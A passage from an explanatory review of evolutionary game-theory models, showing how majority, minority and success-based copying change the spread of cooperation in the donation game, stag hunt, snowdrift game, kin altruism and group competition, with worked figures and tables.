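Here Δ is how much more the other person's strategy earns than her own, and F is how much more common it is, as a share of the group. The numbers β and δ set how sharply she responds to these differences. If both are zero, she switches half the time whatever the payoffs and frequencies, which amounts to proportional copying. The differences in the 2013 paper's formulas have the wrong sign, so people would prefer the worse or rarer strategy. *Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation under Different Learning Rules* (Fernandes, 2021) gives the same rules with signs that fit the 2013 paper's description.

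Molleman and colleagues set β to 1 and δ to 2. In a highly cooperative group in their dilemma, a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches about 60% of the time, while a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator switches about 40% of the time. If 24 of the 30 individuals cooperate, a defector who meets a cooperator and decides by frequency switches 77% of the time.

Nobody in this model takes up a behaviour that has disappeared, so every group ends up uniform. The quantity of interest is the fixation probability of cooperation. Plotted against the starting share of cooperators, its value under proportional copying alone is a straight diagonal, the neutral line. Success copying lowers the chance. Traulsen and colleagues derive a formula for games in which defectors are always ahead by the same amount, as in the donation game. In a group of N people with k cooperators,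 the chance is

(e^(βck) − 1)/(e^(βcN) − 1).

With c = 0.1, β = 1 and 15 cooperators among 30 people, the chance that everyone ends up cooperating is 18%, compared with 50% on the neutral line. Defecting is worth more in Molleman and colleagues' dilemma, so cooperation is less likely to take over. With their settings, the model gives the following chances of full cooperation.

| Cooperators at the start | Neutral line | Success copying only | Majority copying, g = 0.25 | Majority copying, g = 0.5 | Proportional copying, g = 0.5 |
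|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 30% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 27% | 8.6% |
| 21 | 70% | 4.3% | 39% | 80% | 22% |
| 27 | 90% | 33% | 82% | 99% | 59% |

Under success copying alone, the chance is below the neutral line for every starting number of cooperators, and it is tiny unless almost everyone cooperates at the start. As g rises, the curve becomes S-shaped, nearly flat at low starting numbers, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. At g = 0.5, it crosses the neutral line at 19 cooperators, slightly above the 58% at which the pushes balance in this version of the model. At g = 0.25, they balance at 80%, but the push back towards full cooperation is so weak that random fluctuations often undo it, and even starting with 27 cooperators gives a chance slightly below the neutral line.

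The last column is needed to judge majority copying fairly, because raising g strengthens frequency copying but also weakens success copying, and weaker success copying would help cooperators on its own. Molleman and colleagues make this point about competing groups, but it also applies within a single group. At g = 0.5, most of the improvement for a group with nine cooperators comes from weaker success copying, and majority copying reduces it. A lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 0.2% when the other half of learning is proportional copying and about 0.002% when it is majority copying. Majority copying does better than proportional copying only with about 11 or more cooperators. This threshold is well below a majority because a group that drifts above the balance point by chance tends to stay there.

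### The size of s

How much majority copying a population needs depends on s, which the donation game does not determine. Payoffs are measured in units such as money or offspring and a copying bias is measured in probabilities, so comparing them requires knowing how much a given difference in payoffs changes the probability that a person switches. If people respond twice as strongly to payoffs, the same copying bias corresponds to half the value of s.

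Molleman (2014) derived an approximation to the small-group model in his doctoral thesis. Its frequency term has the same form as in the second game, with s = δ/β. The groups of 30 therefore have s = 2, ten times the value in the paper's large-population illustration. Both models have a threshold share of majority copying needed to protect full cooperation, but in the same dilemma it is two-thirds of learning when s is 0.2 and only about a fifth in the small-group version.

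Other studies use the same weighted sum with different scales. Skyrms (2005), in *Dynamics of Conformist Bias*, sets s to 1 for simplicity, and notes that the attraction of a common strategy could be any increasing function of its frequency. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, divide payoff differences by the largest one possible, so that success copying and frequency copying have the same maximum strength. In the donation game without punishment, the payoff difference is always at its maximum, so this amounts to setting s equal to c. In a donation game with c = 0.1, s is therefore 1 under the first choice and 0.1 under the second, and the results are very different.

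| Choice of scale | s | Share of majority copying needed | Cooperators needed at the start if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henrich and Boyd | 0.1 | more than 50% | cooperation is not stable |
| Molleman and colleagues, large population | 0.2 | more than 33% | more than 75% |
| Skyrms | 1 | more than 9% | more than 55% |
| Molleman and colleagues, groups of 30 | 2 | more than 5% | more than 52.5% |

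Henrich and Boyd think the share of majority copying is extremely unlikely to exceed one-half, because above that level no new practice could displace a common one, however much better it was. They conclude that majority copying is unlikely to maintain cooperation directly. But the condition g > c/(c + s) is easy to meet when the cost is small, and they argue that the cost of punishing defectors can be very small. Where nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, punishers have to act only when somebody defects by mistake. The share of majority copying needed to keep punishment common is then roughly the error rate times the cost of punishing divided by the cost of being punished. If people defect by mistake 1% of the time and punishing costs a quarter as much as being punished, that share is about 0.25%. Punishment in turn makes defection unprofitable.

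*DyPy*, a software package for simulating games, lets the user set the scale. Nande, Ferdowsian and colleagues (2020) used it to reproduce the effect in a prisoner's dilemma among 100 people. Cooperation appeared as majority copying became stronger, and when all learning was majority copying, about half of the runs ended with everyone cooperating. By default, populations start roughly evenly split, so a rule that ignores payoffs would be expected to produce full cooperation about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that majority copying favours cooperation. Fernandes found that majority copying also produced two stable outcomes in several other games, but only when it made up a considerable share of learning. Since he set both responses to the same sharpness, how large that share must be again depends on the size of the payoffs.

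The sensible way to set the value of s would be to measure both responses in the same people. Without that measurement, the 75% and 25% in the worked example illustrate how the forces combine but do not predict how a real group would behave.

### What the second game leaves out

In the second game, the pull of the majority grows linearly from zero at an even split to its maximum when everyone agrees. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) replaces the line with an S-shaped curve that can be gentle or almost a step. With a step, any majority attracts people as strongly as a unanimous group does. In the worked example, majority copying would then spread cooperation from any start above 50%, rather than above 75%, and minority copying would hold cooperators at about 50% instead of 25%. Majority copying still could not spread cooperation from below 50%,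 nor could minority copying hold cooperators above it, because the pull switches direction at an even split.

De and colleagues also found that strongly conformist populations are slower to start moving to a more rewarding norm. If the response is steep enough, however, they change very fast once about half have switched. In a social dilemma, defecting is the more rewarding choice for each person, so majority copying can delay the loss of cooperation and then speed it up.

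A single s also can't represent people who favour slight majorities but resist large ones, like the learners with five role models whose population settled at 81% or 19%. Such learners might keep cooperators above half the population without making everyone cooperate. The equation also leaves out the overshooting and cycles that very strong minority copying causes, because it moves the population smoothly towards its balance point and stops there.

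The equation for dp/dt also simplifies success copying by assuming that switching rises in proportion to the payoff difference. Under the pairwise rule it levels off, since a probability cannot exceed 1. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that this rule does not lead to the replicator equation even in an infinite population. The two nearly coincide only when people respond weakly. With a sharp response of β = 50 and δ = 10, which keeps s at 0.2, and with c = 0.1, a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches 99% of the time. A larger cost could hardly make her more likely to switch, and a larger majority could hardly make a frequency copier more likely to join it. The outcome then depends mostly on which kind of learning happens more often, and majority copying must make up almost half of learning to protect full cooperation, compared with a third under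 the equation. At g = 0.4 the equation has a threshold of 87.5%, whereas under the sharp pairwise rule cooperation is lost from any starting level unless chance prevents it.

### Losing a protected minority by chance

In the worked example, minority copying keeps cooperators at 25% only as long as the population is large. In a finite population, the number of cooperators fluctuates and eventually reaches zero or the whole population. Combining success copying with minority copying pushes the population towards a mix of cooperators and defectors, as an anti-coordination game does. For such games, Antal and Scheuring show in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size. They used a different copying process, but *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) describes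 the same exponential growth for coexisting strategies more generally.

In the worked example, with pairwise copying and β = 1, a population of 100 that starts with 25 cooperators stays mixed for about 145 rounds on average, where a round is one learning event per person. If all copying were proportional, it would stay mixed for about 112 rounds, so the protection adds little at this population size. A population of 1,000 stays mixed for roughly 20,000 rounds, compared with 1,100 if all copying were proportional. Sharper responses have much the same effect as a larger population, because both make the push stronger relative to the noise.

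When the mixture breaks down, cooperators nearly always disappear, because 25% is much closer to zero than to 100%. In the population of 100, cooperation is lost about 98.5% of the time, compared with 75% under proportional copying alone. Minority copying thus makes cooperators last longer but removes most of their chance of taking over. Traulsen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 20-person snowdrift game with a balance just below one-half. There, doubling the sharpness of copying cut the chance of universal cooperation from about 15% to about 2%.

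Cooperation can return after it is lost if people occasionally try it without having seen it. In a large population of defectors with the same settings, a lone cooperator has about a 5% chance of starting a new minority of cooperators under minority copying. The chance is close to zero under majority or proportional copying, because success copying works against her from the start and nothing offsets it.

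## Games that reward matching and games that reward differing

In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, unlike in the donation game, the better choice depends on what others do. Success copying alone therefore has a balance point in these two games. Majority and minority copying move that point and can remove it. Only the payoff term in the formula for the net push changes.

### The stag hunt

When a share p of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4p on average and hare hunters earn 3. The net push towards stag hunting is therefore

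net push = (1 − g)(4p − 3) + g·s(2p − 1).

The payoff term changes sign at three-quarters and the frequency term at one-half. Under majority copying both terms rise with p, so their sum changes sign somewhere in between, at

p* = [3(1 − g) + gs] / [4(1 − g) + 2gs].

This is a weighted average of three-quarters and one-half, and the weight on one-half grows with g. Skyrms also describes the tipping point moving towards the centre. Suppose 70% of people hunt stag. They earn 2.8 and the hare hunters earn 3, so success copying alone would slowly end stag hunting. If half of all learning is majority copying, its effect outweighs this small difference in earnings, and everyone comes to hunt stag.

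Mild minority copying has the opposite effect, moving the tipping point away from one-half, and strong minority copying removes the tipping point. The table uses s = 1 for majority copying and s = −1 for minority copying.

| Share of learning that follows frequency (g) | With majority copying, everyone hunts stag if the starting share is above | With minority copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | everyone hunts stag if the starting share is above 75% |
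| 0.25 | 71% | everyone hunts stag if the starting share is above 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% | stag hunting disappears |
| 0.75 | 60% | stag hunting disappears |
| 0.9 | 55% | 43% hunt stag |

Minority copying ends stag hunting first because people lose less by leaving that norm. A person who switches to hare when everyone hunts stag loses only 1, and the attraction of being different outweighs that loss once g is above one-half. Switching to stag when everyone hunts hare loses 3, so the hare norm lasts until g reaches three-quarters. Above that level neither norm is stable, and the population settles into a mixture that pays less on average than either norm. With 43% hunting stag, most stag hunters get nothing, and the average payoff is about 2.4, compared with 3 if everyone hunted hare and 4 if everyone hunted stag.

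Majority copying helps stag hunters here only because their tipping point lies above one-half. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, stag hunting would spread from any share above a quarter, and majority copying would raise that threshold, to a third at g = 0.5. A population with 30% stag hunters would then end up hunting hare, although success copying alone would have led everyone to hunt stag. Skyrms makes this point with drivers who are all blind in the right eye, so that two drivers each get 3 if both keep right and 1 if both keep left. He concludes that conformist bias is not the same as group solidarity, which would presumably favour whatever benefits everyone.

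Minority copying has the reverse effect in the stag hunt with the lower-value hare. The hare norm becomes unstable before the stag norm does, and if g is between one-half and three-quarters, any mixed population ends up all hunting stag. The direction of these effects depends on whether the hare is worth more or less than 2, which is what a stag hunter expects to earn when her partner is equally likely to choose either animal. Above 2, majority copying makes stag hunting easier to establish and mild minority copying makes it harder. Below 2, these effects are reversed.

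In the coordination game that Molleman and colleagues used, everyone earns 1 if all follow the better norm and 0.2 if all follow the worse one. Under success copying, the better norm takes over if it starts with a share above a third. With s = 0.2 and half of learning following the majority, it needs more than 40%. They conclude that conformism has only a marginal effect in coordination games, which is a fair description of how far the threshold moves. But in a population where 35% start with the better norm, that shift leads everyone to the worse norm, so they each earn 0.2 instead of 1.

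These thresholds assume a well-mixed population. On a square grid, the combination can promote cooperation more. *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2018) models players who copy their neighbours' way of learning as well as their strategies. In this model, cooperators take over in a wider range of stag hunts than under success copying alone.

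### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game that Molleman and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 0.6 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.2 and the defector earns 1. If a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.2 + 0.4p on average and defectors earn p. The advantage of cooperating is therefore −0.6(p − 1/3), which is positive when p is below one-third and negative when p is above it, so success copying alone holds the population at one-third cooperators.

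With s = 0.2, majority copying adds a term that rises with p:

net push = −0.6(1 − g)(p − 1/3) + 0.4g(p − 1/2).

At one-third cooperators, the two strategies have equal payoffs, so success copying has no effect. Defectors are the majority, so majority copying makes cooperators rarer. As cooperators become rarer, their payoff rises above that of defectors, and at g = 0.25 this advantage stops the decline at 29%. Minority copying reverses the sign of the second term, so cooperators, the rarer type, increase until their lower payoff stops the rise, at 36% when g = 0.25.

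The net push is zero at (1 − 2g)/(3 − 5g) for majority copying and at 1/(3 − g) for minority copying.

| Share of learning that follows frequency (g) | With majority copying | With minority copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% cooperate | 33% cooperate |
| 0.25 | 29% cooperate | 36% cooperate |
| 0.4 | 20% cooperate | 38% cooperate |
| 0.6 | nobody cooperates | 42% cooperate |
| 0.8 | everyone cooperates from a start above 60%, otherwise nobody | 45% cooperate |
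| 0.9 | everyone cooperates from a start above 53%, otherwise nobody | 48% cooperate |

The two changes in the majority column depend on what happens when cooperators are rare and when defectors are rare. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0.2 more than they do, but majority copying works against her with a strength of 0.2. These effects balance when half of learning follows frequency (g = 1/2), so rare cooperators cannot spread at or above that value. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.4 more than they do, so stopping him from spreading takes more majority copying, and full cooperation becomes stable only when g exceeds two-thirds.

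When g is between one-half and two-thirds, cooperation dies out from any mixed start. At g = 0.6, the two terms change with p at equal and opposite rates, so the net push is −0.04 at every share of cooperators. The snowdrift game then behaves like a donation game under success copying. When g is above two-thirds, it behaves like a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

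Proportional copying leaves the balance at one-third and only slows the approach to it.

The population's average payoff, 1.2p − 0.6p², rises with the share of cooperators, so these shifts affect everyone's earnings. The average is 0.33 under success copying, 0.29 with the weak majority copying of the second row and 0.36 with equally weak minority copying. Minority copying cannot raise it above 0.45, its value when half the population cooperates. Strong majority copying can raise it to 0.6, but only if a majority already cooperates. If a population has settled at one-third cooperators under success copying and then switches to strong majority copying, cooperation disappears.

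As in the stag hunt, the direction of these effects depends on whether the share of cooperators at the game's equilibrium under success copying alone is above or below one-half. Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, worked this out for a well-mixed population before turning to networks. When the snowdrift game's cost-to-benefit ratio, c/(2b − c), is below one-half, most people cooperate under success copying, and majority copying favours cooperators. It works against them when the ratio is above one-half.

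For example, with b = 4 and c = 2, the ratio is one-third and two-thirds of drivers shovel. Peña and colleagues divide payoff differences by the largest payoff gap in the game, so s is 4 here. If a tenth of learning is majority copying, the share of shovellers rises to 74%. If majority copying makes up between a fifth and a third of learning, everyone ends up shovelling from any mixed start, and above a third the outcome depends on the start. If a tenth of learning is minority copying instead, the share of shovellers falls to 63%. Majority copying therefore helps cooperators in the snowdrift game when the ratio is low, and minority copying helps them when it is high.

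### How long a mixture lasts

Molleman and colleagues also measured how majority copying affects the time a small group takes to become uniform by chance. They again used groups of 30 and pairwise comparison, but started with 10 cooperators and set both β and δ to 1. Their model gives the following averages. The bottom row extends the model to minority copying by making δ negative.

| How people learn | Rounds until everyone behaves alike | Chance that everyone ends up cooperating |
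|---|---|---|
| Success copying only | 60 | 8% |
| Half success copying, half proportional copying | 48 | 20% |
| Proportional copying only | 36 | 33% |
| Half success copying, half majority copying | 17 | 14% |
| Majority copying only | 9 | 10% |
| Half success copying, half minority copying | 320 | 21% |

Molleman and colleagues attribute the shorter waiting time to two effects, and the table shows their sizes. Replacing half of success copying with frequency copying weakens the force that brings a rare strategy back, which alone shortens the wait from 60 rounds to 48. The preference for the common strategy then shortens it to 17. Minority copying adds a second force that protects the rarer strategy, and the mixture lasts more than five times as long as under success copying alone.

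A group wouldn't always want a mixture to last longer. In this snowdrift game, the group earns most if everyone ends up cooperating and least if nobody does. When 10 of the 30 members start as cooperators, the group is twice as likely to end with nobody cooperating as with everyone cooperating under proportional copying, and the gap is much larger under every other rule.

In the model, each person must also be either a cooperator or a defector. Molleman and colleagues point out that people might instead copy a tendency, such as cooperating one time in three. Everyone could then share the same tendency while still using both behaviours. Majority copying would be unlikely to destroy that mixture and might even protect it, since a person who always defected would be in the minority. But a learner who sees a neighbour cooperate once cannot tell whether the neighbour always cooperates or does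 so a third of the time. She would have to watch many rounds to find out, and Molleman and colleagues doubt that such tendencies pass easily from one person to another.

### When only some people follow the majority

The results so far assume that everyone uses the same mixture of learning rules, but the outcome changes if people specialise. Molleman, van den Berg and Weissing (2014), in *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, simulated groups of eight playing an anti-coordination game that is in equilibrium when two people choose one option and six choose the other. In some groups, every member followed payoffs half the time and the majority half the time. In others, four members always followed payoffs and four always followed the majority. The groups of specialists took 50% longer on average to reach the point where everyone chose the same option.

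The reason is that members of a specialised group divide the roles. The four majority copiers all adopt the common option, and the payoff followers split evenly between the two options. Everyone using the rare option is then a payoff follower, who never copies the majority, so majority copying cannot eliminate it. In a group of all-rounders, either of the two people using the rare option may copy the majority at their next decision, and two such decisions in a row eliminate it. Losing the rare option reduces earnings, because each member gains an average of 112.5 points per round at the balance but loses 75 in a uniform group.

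In *Conformism across games*, Rozzi (2025) also starts from specialisation and asks whether conformists or rational players do better. His conformists adopt whichever strategy more than half of the population uses, which is the most extreme form of majority copying. His rational players choose the strategy that pays more given what others do, so in these games they are anti-coordinators. The effort of working out the payoffs reduces what the rational players gain. Rozzi finds the same results for anti-coordination games and for what he calls conflict games.

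In one case of his game, two cooperators get 0.4 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 0.6 and the cooperator gets 0.1. Cooperating and defecting earn the same when one-third of people cooperate. Suppose 40% of the population are conformists and the rest are rational players. The conformists see that most people defect, so they all defect. Cooperating then earns more than defecting until five in nine of the rational players cooperate, which brings the share of cooperators in the whole population back to one-third. Both strategies then earn 0.2 on average, so the conformists lose nothing by following the majority, and they come out ahead because they avoid the effort of thinking.

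This argument holds whenever conformists are in the minority, so a stable population never has fewer conformists than rational players. Once conformists are the majority, the rational players may be too few to offset them, and the two types can end up using opposite strategies. Suppose thinking lowers a player's payoff by 0.11. If the conformists have settled on cooperating, the population is stable when 70% are conformists who all cooperate and 30% are rational players who all defect. Both types then earn 0.31, after the deduction for thinking. If the conformists have settled on defecting, they take over completely and everyone earns nothing. A rational player who cooperated alone would gain 0.1, less than the 0.11 she would lose by thinking.

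Rozzi reaches a favourable verdict on conformity and Molleman and colleagues an unfavourable one, but they ask different questions. Molleman and colleagues ask what happens to a group when all its members follow the majority more often, and find that the mixture of behaviours breaks down. Rozzi asks whether a person loses by following the majority while others adjust around her, and finds that she does not, provided enough of them adjust. He also assumes that behaviour reaches an equilibrium for every share of conformists and that chance plays no part, so the rational players always restore the balance exactly. Molleman and colleagues' homogeneous groups have no separate set of players to restore it, and a member who follows payoffs at one decision may follow the majority at the next and undo the correction.

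## Altruism among relatives and competition between groups

In a well-mixed population, cooperators in the donation game always earn c less than defectors, because both receive the same amount of help. This is no longer true if cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, a pattern called assortment. Suppose each player meets someone with her own strategy with probability m, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a share p of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability m + (1 − m)p, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − m)p. The difference is m, however many cooperators there are. Cooperators therefore earn mb − c more than defectors, and success copying spreads cooperation if

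mb > c.

With b = 4 and c = 2, cooperators do better than defectors only if m is above one-half. If m is 0.6 and 10% of the population cooperates, cooperators meet a cooperator 64% of the time and earn 0.56 on average, while defectors meet one 4% of the time and earn 0.16. Cooperators can meet each other this often because relatives tend to behave alike, or because people live in groups with different habits. Majority and minority copying affect both kinds of sorting.

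### Altruism among relatives

Hamilton's rule is another form of the condition mb > c. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed that a gene for altruism spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the altruist and the person she helps. Since r is one-half between parents and children and between full siblings, the benefit to the relative must be more than twice the cost to the altruist.

Hamilton's rule concerns altruism that people inherit through their genes. In *Conformity and content-biased cultural transmission in the evolution of altruism*, Denton, Ram and Feldman (2022) studied altruism that people learn, partly from their parents and partly from other adults. The preprint, *Oblique transmission, conformity, and preference in the evolution of altruism* (2020), gives the conditions under which a few altruists can spread in a population where everyone else is selfish.

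In the model, a child learns from one of her two parents with probability v. Otherwise she learns from the adult population by majority, minority or proportional copying. Having picked up altruism, she keeps it with probability q and turns selfish with probability 1 − q. Altruists lose c in fitness, and anyone who receives help gains b. Altruism spreads if

q × [v(1 − c + mb) + (1 − v)·a·(1 − c + m₀b)] > 1.

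The left side is the number of altruists in the next generation for each altruist in this one. The factor a measures how copying from other adults changes the share of a rare behaviour. It is 1 under proportional copying, below 1 under majority copying and above 1 under minority copying. With three role models, a equals 1 − D. An altruist receives help because of assortment with probability m if she learned altruism from a parent and m₀ if she learned it from someone else. Both probabilities depend on who helps whom.

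| Who helps | m | m₀ | Condition if altruism is purely genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent, picked at random, helps the child | 1/2 | 0 | b/2 > c |
| The parent from whom the child learns helps the child | 1 | 0 | b/2 > c |
| Siblings who learn from the same parent help each other | q | 0 | b/2 > c |
| People help others of their generation, whom they meet assortatively | m | m | mb > c |

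An altruist who learned from a parent has at least one altruistic parent. If the parent who helps is picked at random, there is a one-half chance that it is the parent who taught the child. If the parent who teaches also helps, the child is certain to receive help. Siblings who both learn from an altruistic parent both become altruists unless one of them turns selfish, so m equals q. A child who learned altruism from an unrelated adult gains nothing from this sorting, because altruists are rare and her parents and siblings are almost certainly selfish.

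The next table gives the smallest benefit at which altruism spreads when the cost is 0.1 and nobody who learns altruism drops it (q = 1). In the last three columns, children learn from a parent 90% of the time. D is 0.5 for majority copying and −1 for minority copying. For people who meet assortatively, m is 0.5.

| Who helps | Genes only | Parents only | Some majority copying | Some proportional copying | Some minority copying |
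|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| The parent who teaches | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Siblings | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| People who meet assortatively | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Compared with proportional copying, majority copying makes it harder for altruism to spread and minority copying makes it easier, in all four cases, because altruism starts out rare. Even so, altruism can spread more easily with some majority copying than under purely genetic inheritance, as in the two middle rows. A child shares only half of her genes with a parent or sibling, but if she learns from the parent who helps her, their behaviour matches completely. That advantage can outweigh the effect of a small amount of majority copying.

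Altruism spreads much less easily if learners sometimes drop it. If children learn only from their parents and one in ten of those who pick up altruism turns selfish, the benefit needed for altruism to spread rises from 0.20 to 0.42 when either parent helps, and from 0.10 to 0.23 between siblings. Altruism also needs a larger benefit if costs and benefits multiply instead of adding up, unless relatives do the helping and children learn only from adults other than their parents.

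Under majority copying, altruism always spreads more easily when children learn more from their parents. Under minority copying, people who meet assortatively do better if they learn less from their parents. When relatives help each other there is a trade-off, because learning from parents makes relatives more alike but gives children fewer chances to pick up a rare behaviour from other adults. Learning from other adults wins this trade-off if

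q·a·(1 − c) > 1.

This condition does not depend on the benefit b. With c = 0.1 and q = 1, it holds when a is above 1.11, so even slight minority copying (D below −0.11) is enough. If a quarter of learning comes from other adults and D is −1, altruism spreads in all four cases even if it helps nobody. Minority copying would spread any other rare habit with the same cost just as well.

These conditions describe only how altruism gets started. As Denton and colleagues point out, the two biases swap roles once most people are altruists.

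They also studied a gene that makes its carriers more inclined to altruism, whichever behaviour they first pick up. Copying biases do not affect whether this gene spreads, because carriers are equally likely to end up altruistic whomever they copied. If costs and benefits are additive, the gene spreads when b/2 > c for interactions between siblings and when mb > c for people who meet assortatively, the same conditions as under purely genetic inheritance.

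### Sorting by group

Cooperators also meet each other more often when groups have different habits. Suppose there are two large groups of equal size, with 90% of people cooperating in the first and 10% in the second, and that people play the donation game only within their own group. With b = 4 and c = 2, cooperators earn 1.6 and defectors 3.6 in the first group, while cooperators earn −1.6 and defectors 0.4 in the second. Defectors earn 2 more than cooperators in both groups, but most cooperators live in the group where people earn more, so across the whole population the average cooperator earns 1.28 and the average defector 0.72.

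This average advantage helps cooperation only if a group's success helps its habits spread. If people copy successful members of their own group and nothing else happens, cooperation declines in both groups and the difference between them disappears. An explanation based on groups therefore has to account for both what keeps cooperative groups cooperative and how their habits spread to other groups.

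*Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) offers an explanation with three premises. The first is that reciprocity, reputation and punishment can make almost any behaviour stable within a group once it is common, whether it helps the group or harms it. Majority copying strengthens this effect, and in some circumstances it can stabilise behaviours on its own. In the donation game, for example, a large enough share of majority copying can make some groups entirely cooperative and others entirely defecting.

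The next premise is that culture changes faster than people and ideas move between groups. Newcomers adopt local habits before they can dilute them, so neighbouring groups can remain different for a long time. Genetic differences between large groups of mammals usually do not last, because natural selection is weak compared with migration. Boyd and colleagues note that new norms and practices often spread to everyone in less than a generation.

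Groups compete, and habits that make a group more successful spread at the expense of other habits. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Groups can also compete without violence, by growing faster, sending out more migrants or attracting imitators.

Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people to show how much the speed of cultural change matters. Half the groups started with one norm and half with another, and each norm gave higher payoffs where it was common. Learners who copied successful people chose a role model from outside their group 2% of the time. They measured how well a person's norm predicted the norms of others in her group, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure fell from 1 to about 0.2 when learners responded weakly to payoffs, but stayed at about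 0.8 when they responded strongly.

The measure corresponds to m in the condition mb > c. For cooperators to do better on average, help would have to be worth more than five times its cost when the measure is 0.2, but only more than 1.25 times when it is 0.8. However, the simulation used success copying in a coordination game, so it supports the argument about majority copying only indirectly. As in the second game of Molleman and colleagues, the result depends on each behaviour having an advantage where it is common.

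### Adding punishment

Henrich and Boyd's version of the argument relies on punishment. Where punishers are common, cooperators do better than defectors, but people who cooperate without punishing do slightly better than punishers. If others copy these non-punishers, punishment disappears and defectors again do better than cooperators.

Henrich and Boyd's solution is to add stages to the game. After punishing defectors, people can punish those who failed to punish defectors, then those who failed to punish these non-punishers, and so on. Once nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, each further stage is needed only if someone makes another mistake. In a group of ten where people make mistakes 1% of the time, somebody defects by mistake in about one game in ten. Punishing non-punishers therefore lowers a punisher's average payoff by about a tenth as much as punishing defectors does.

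The disadvantage of punishing shrinks from one stage to the next, so even very weak majority copying eventually outweighs it. Punishment is then stable at that stage, which leaves those who fail to punish at the stage before worse off. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to cooperation itself. This works only when cooperation and punishment are already common, so it preserves cooperation in a group but does not start it. Henrich and Boyd suggest that once one group is cooperative, competition between groups can spread its norms to others, and that genes favouring cooperation and punishment may spread afterwards.

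### How much mixing groups can withstand

In 2020, Denton and colleagues found that migration can erase differences between groups even if people copy the majority. They concluded that the effect of conformity on cooperation through group selection may be more complicated than researchers had thought.

A simple case of Boyd and Richerson's model shows how the differences can disappear. Imagine a large number of groups, half of them mostly cooperative and half mostly defecting. In each generation, people copy the majority in their own group, and then newcomers from the population at large replace a share μ of each group's members. With D = 0.5 and 10% newcomers, the cooperative groups settle at 87% cooperators and the others at 13%. With 15% newcomers, the groups cannot stay different. As soon as one behaviour becomes slightly more common in the population as a whole, newcomers carry it into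 every group, and it eventually takes over everywhere. The differences last only if

μ/(1 − μ) < D/3.

The limit is about one newcomer in thirty when D is 0.1, one in seven when D is 0.5 and about one in four when D is 1. Above the limit, which behaviour wins does not depend on whether it benefits the group. If most groups defected at the start, migration would end cooperation.

Simulations of other kinds of learning give similar results. *Movement and conformity interact to establish local behavioural traditions in animal populations* describes two neighbouring populations that kept separate traditions when conformity was strong relative to movement. When conformity was relatively weak, one behaviour took over both populations, and their relative sizes influenced which one. Without conformity, both populations usually ended up with a mixture. In *Bridging theory and data*, mild conformity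 was enough to keep groups different if nobody migrated, but stronger conformity was needed if people did. Unbiased copying and anticonformity left little difference between groups.

Minority copying is a poor basis for competition between groups. It helps whichever type is rarer in a group, so all groups tend towards a similar mixture of cooperators and defectors.

### The first cooperator

Even where migration is rare, a population of defectors starts with no cooperative groups. Molleman and colleagues studied how cooperation might spread from a single person. They divided 1,000 people into between 10 and 200 equal groups. Within each group, people sometimes copied successful members and otherwise copied the majority. Occasionally, someone compared her payoff with that of a person in another group and sometimes copied that person's strategy. These comparisons were so rare that everyone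 in each group was using the same strategy again before the next one.

Cooperation was more likely to take over the whole population when majority copying made up a larger share of learning. The gain could come from conformity or, as in a single group, from weaker success copying. Molleman and colleagues therefore ran the same model with random copying in place of majority copying. Cooperation spread more easily with random copying, for every group size and every share of frequency-based learning they tried. They concluded that conformity hinders the evolution of cooperation, because success copying and majority copying both push a cooperator who enters a group of defectors to defect.

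The size of this effect depends on group size. Suppose half of learning follows success, with the same responses to payoffs and frequencies as in the earlier groups of 30 (β = 1 and δ = 2).

| Chance of taking over a group of five | Other half proportional copying | Other half majority copying |
|---|---|---|
| A lone cooperator among defectors | 15% | 10% |
| A lone defector among cooperators | 27% | 18% |

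In the groups of 30, the lone cooperator's chance was far below 1% under either rule, and about a hundred times smaller with majority copying than with the other rule. Cooperation is therefore much more likely to start in small groups, and majority copying makes it almost impossible for cooperation to start in large ones.

The table also shows that majority copying protects cooperative groups from lone defectors. Under both rules, a lone defector is nearly twice as likely to take over a group as a lone cooperator, so once one group is cooperative, its chance of converting the others is about the same under either rule. In this model, majority copying harms cooperation mostly at the start, when the first cooperator has to convert her own group.

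The effect of conformity on cooperation therefore depends partly on how groups compete. If a successful group replaces an unsuccessful one as a whole, conformity still protects cooperators against lone defectors, and cooperators do not have to convert groups of defectors one person at a time. According to Molleman and colleagues, a more detailed simulation study found that conformity could promote cooperation when groups replaced each other, but that cooperation could not evolve when cooperators had to spread from group to group one at a time. The starting point also matters. In work by Molleman and others, cited in Denton and colleagues' preprint, conformity could help altruism spread if one group was already fully altruistic, but prevented its spread if altruists first appeared as rare individuals.

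### Groups that break up every generation

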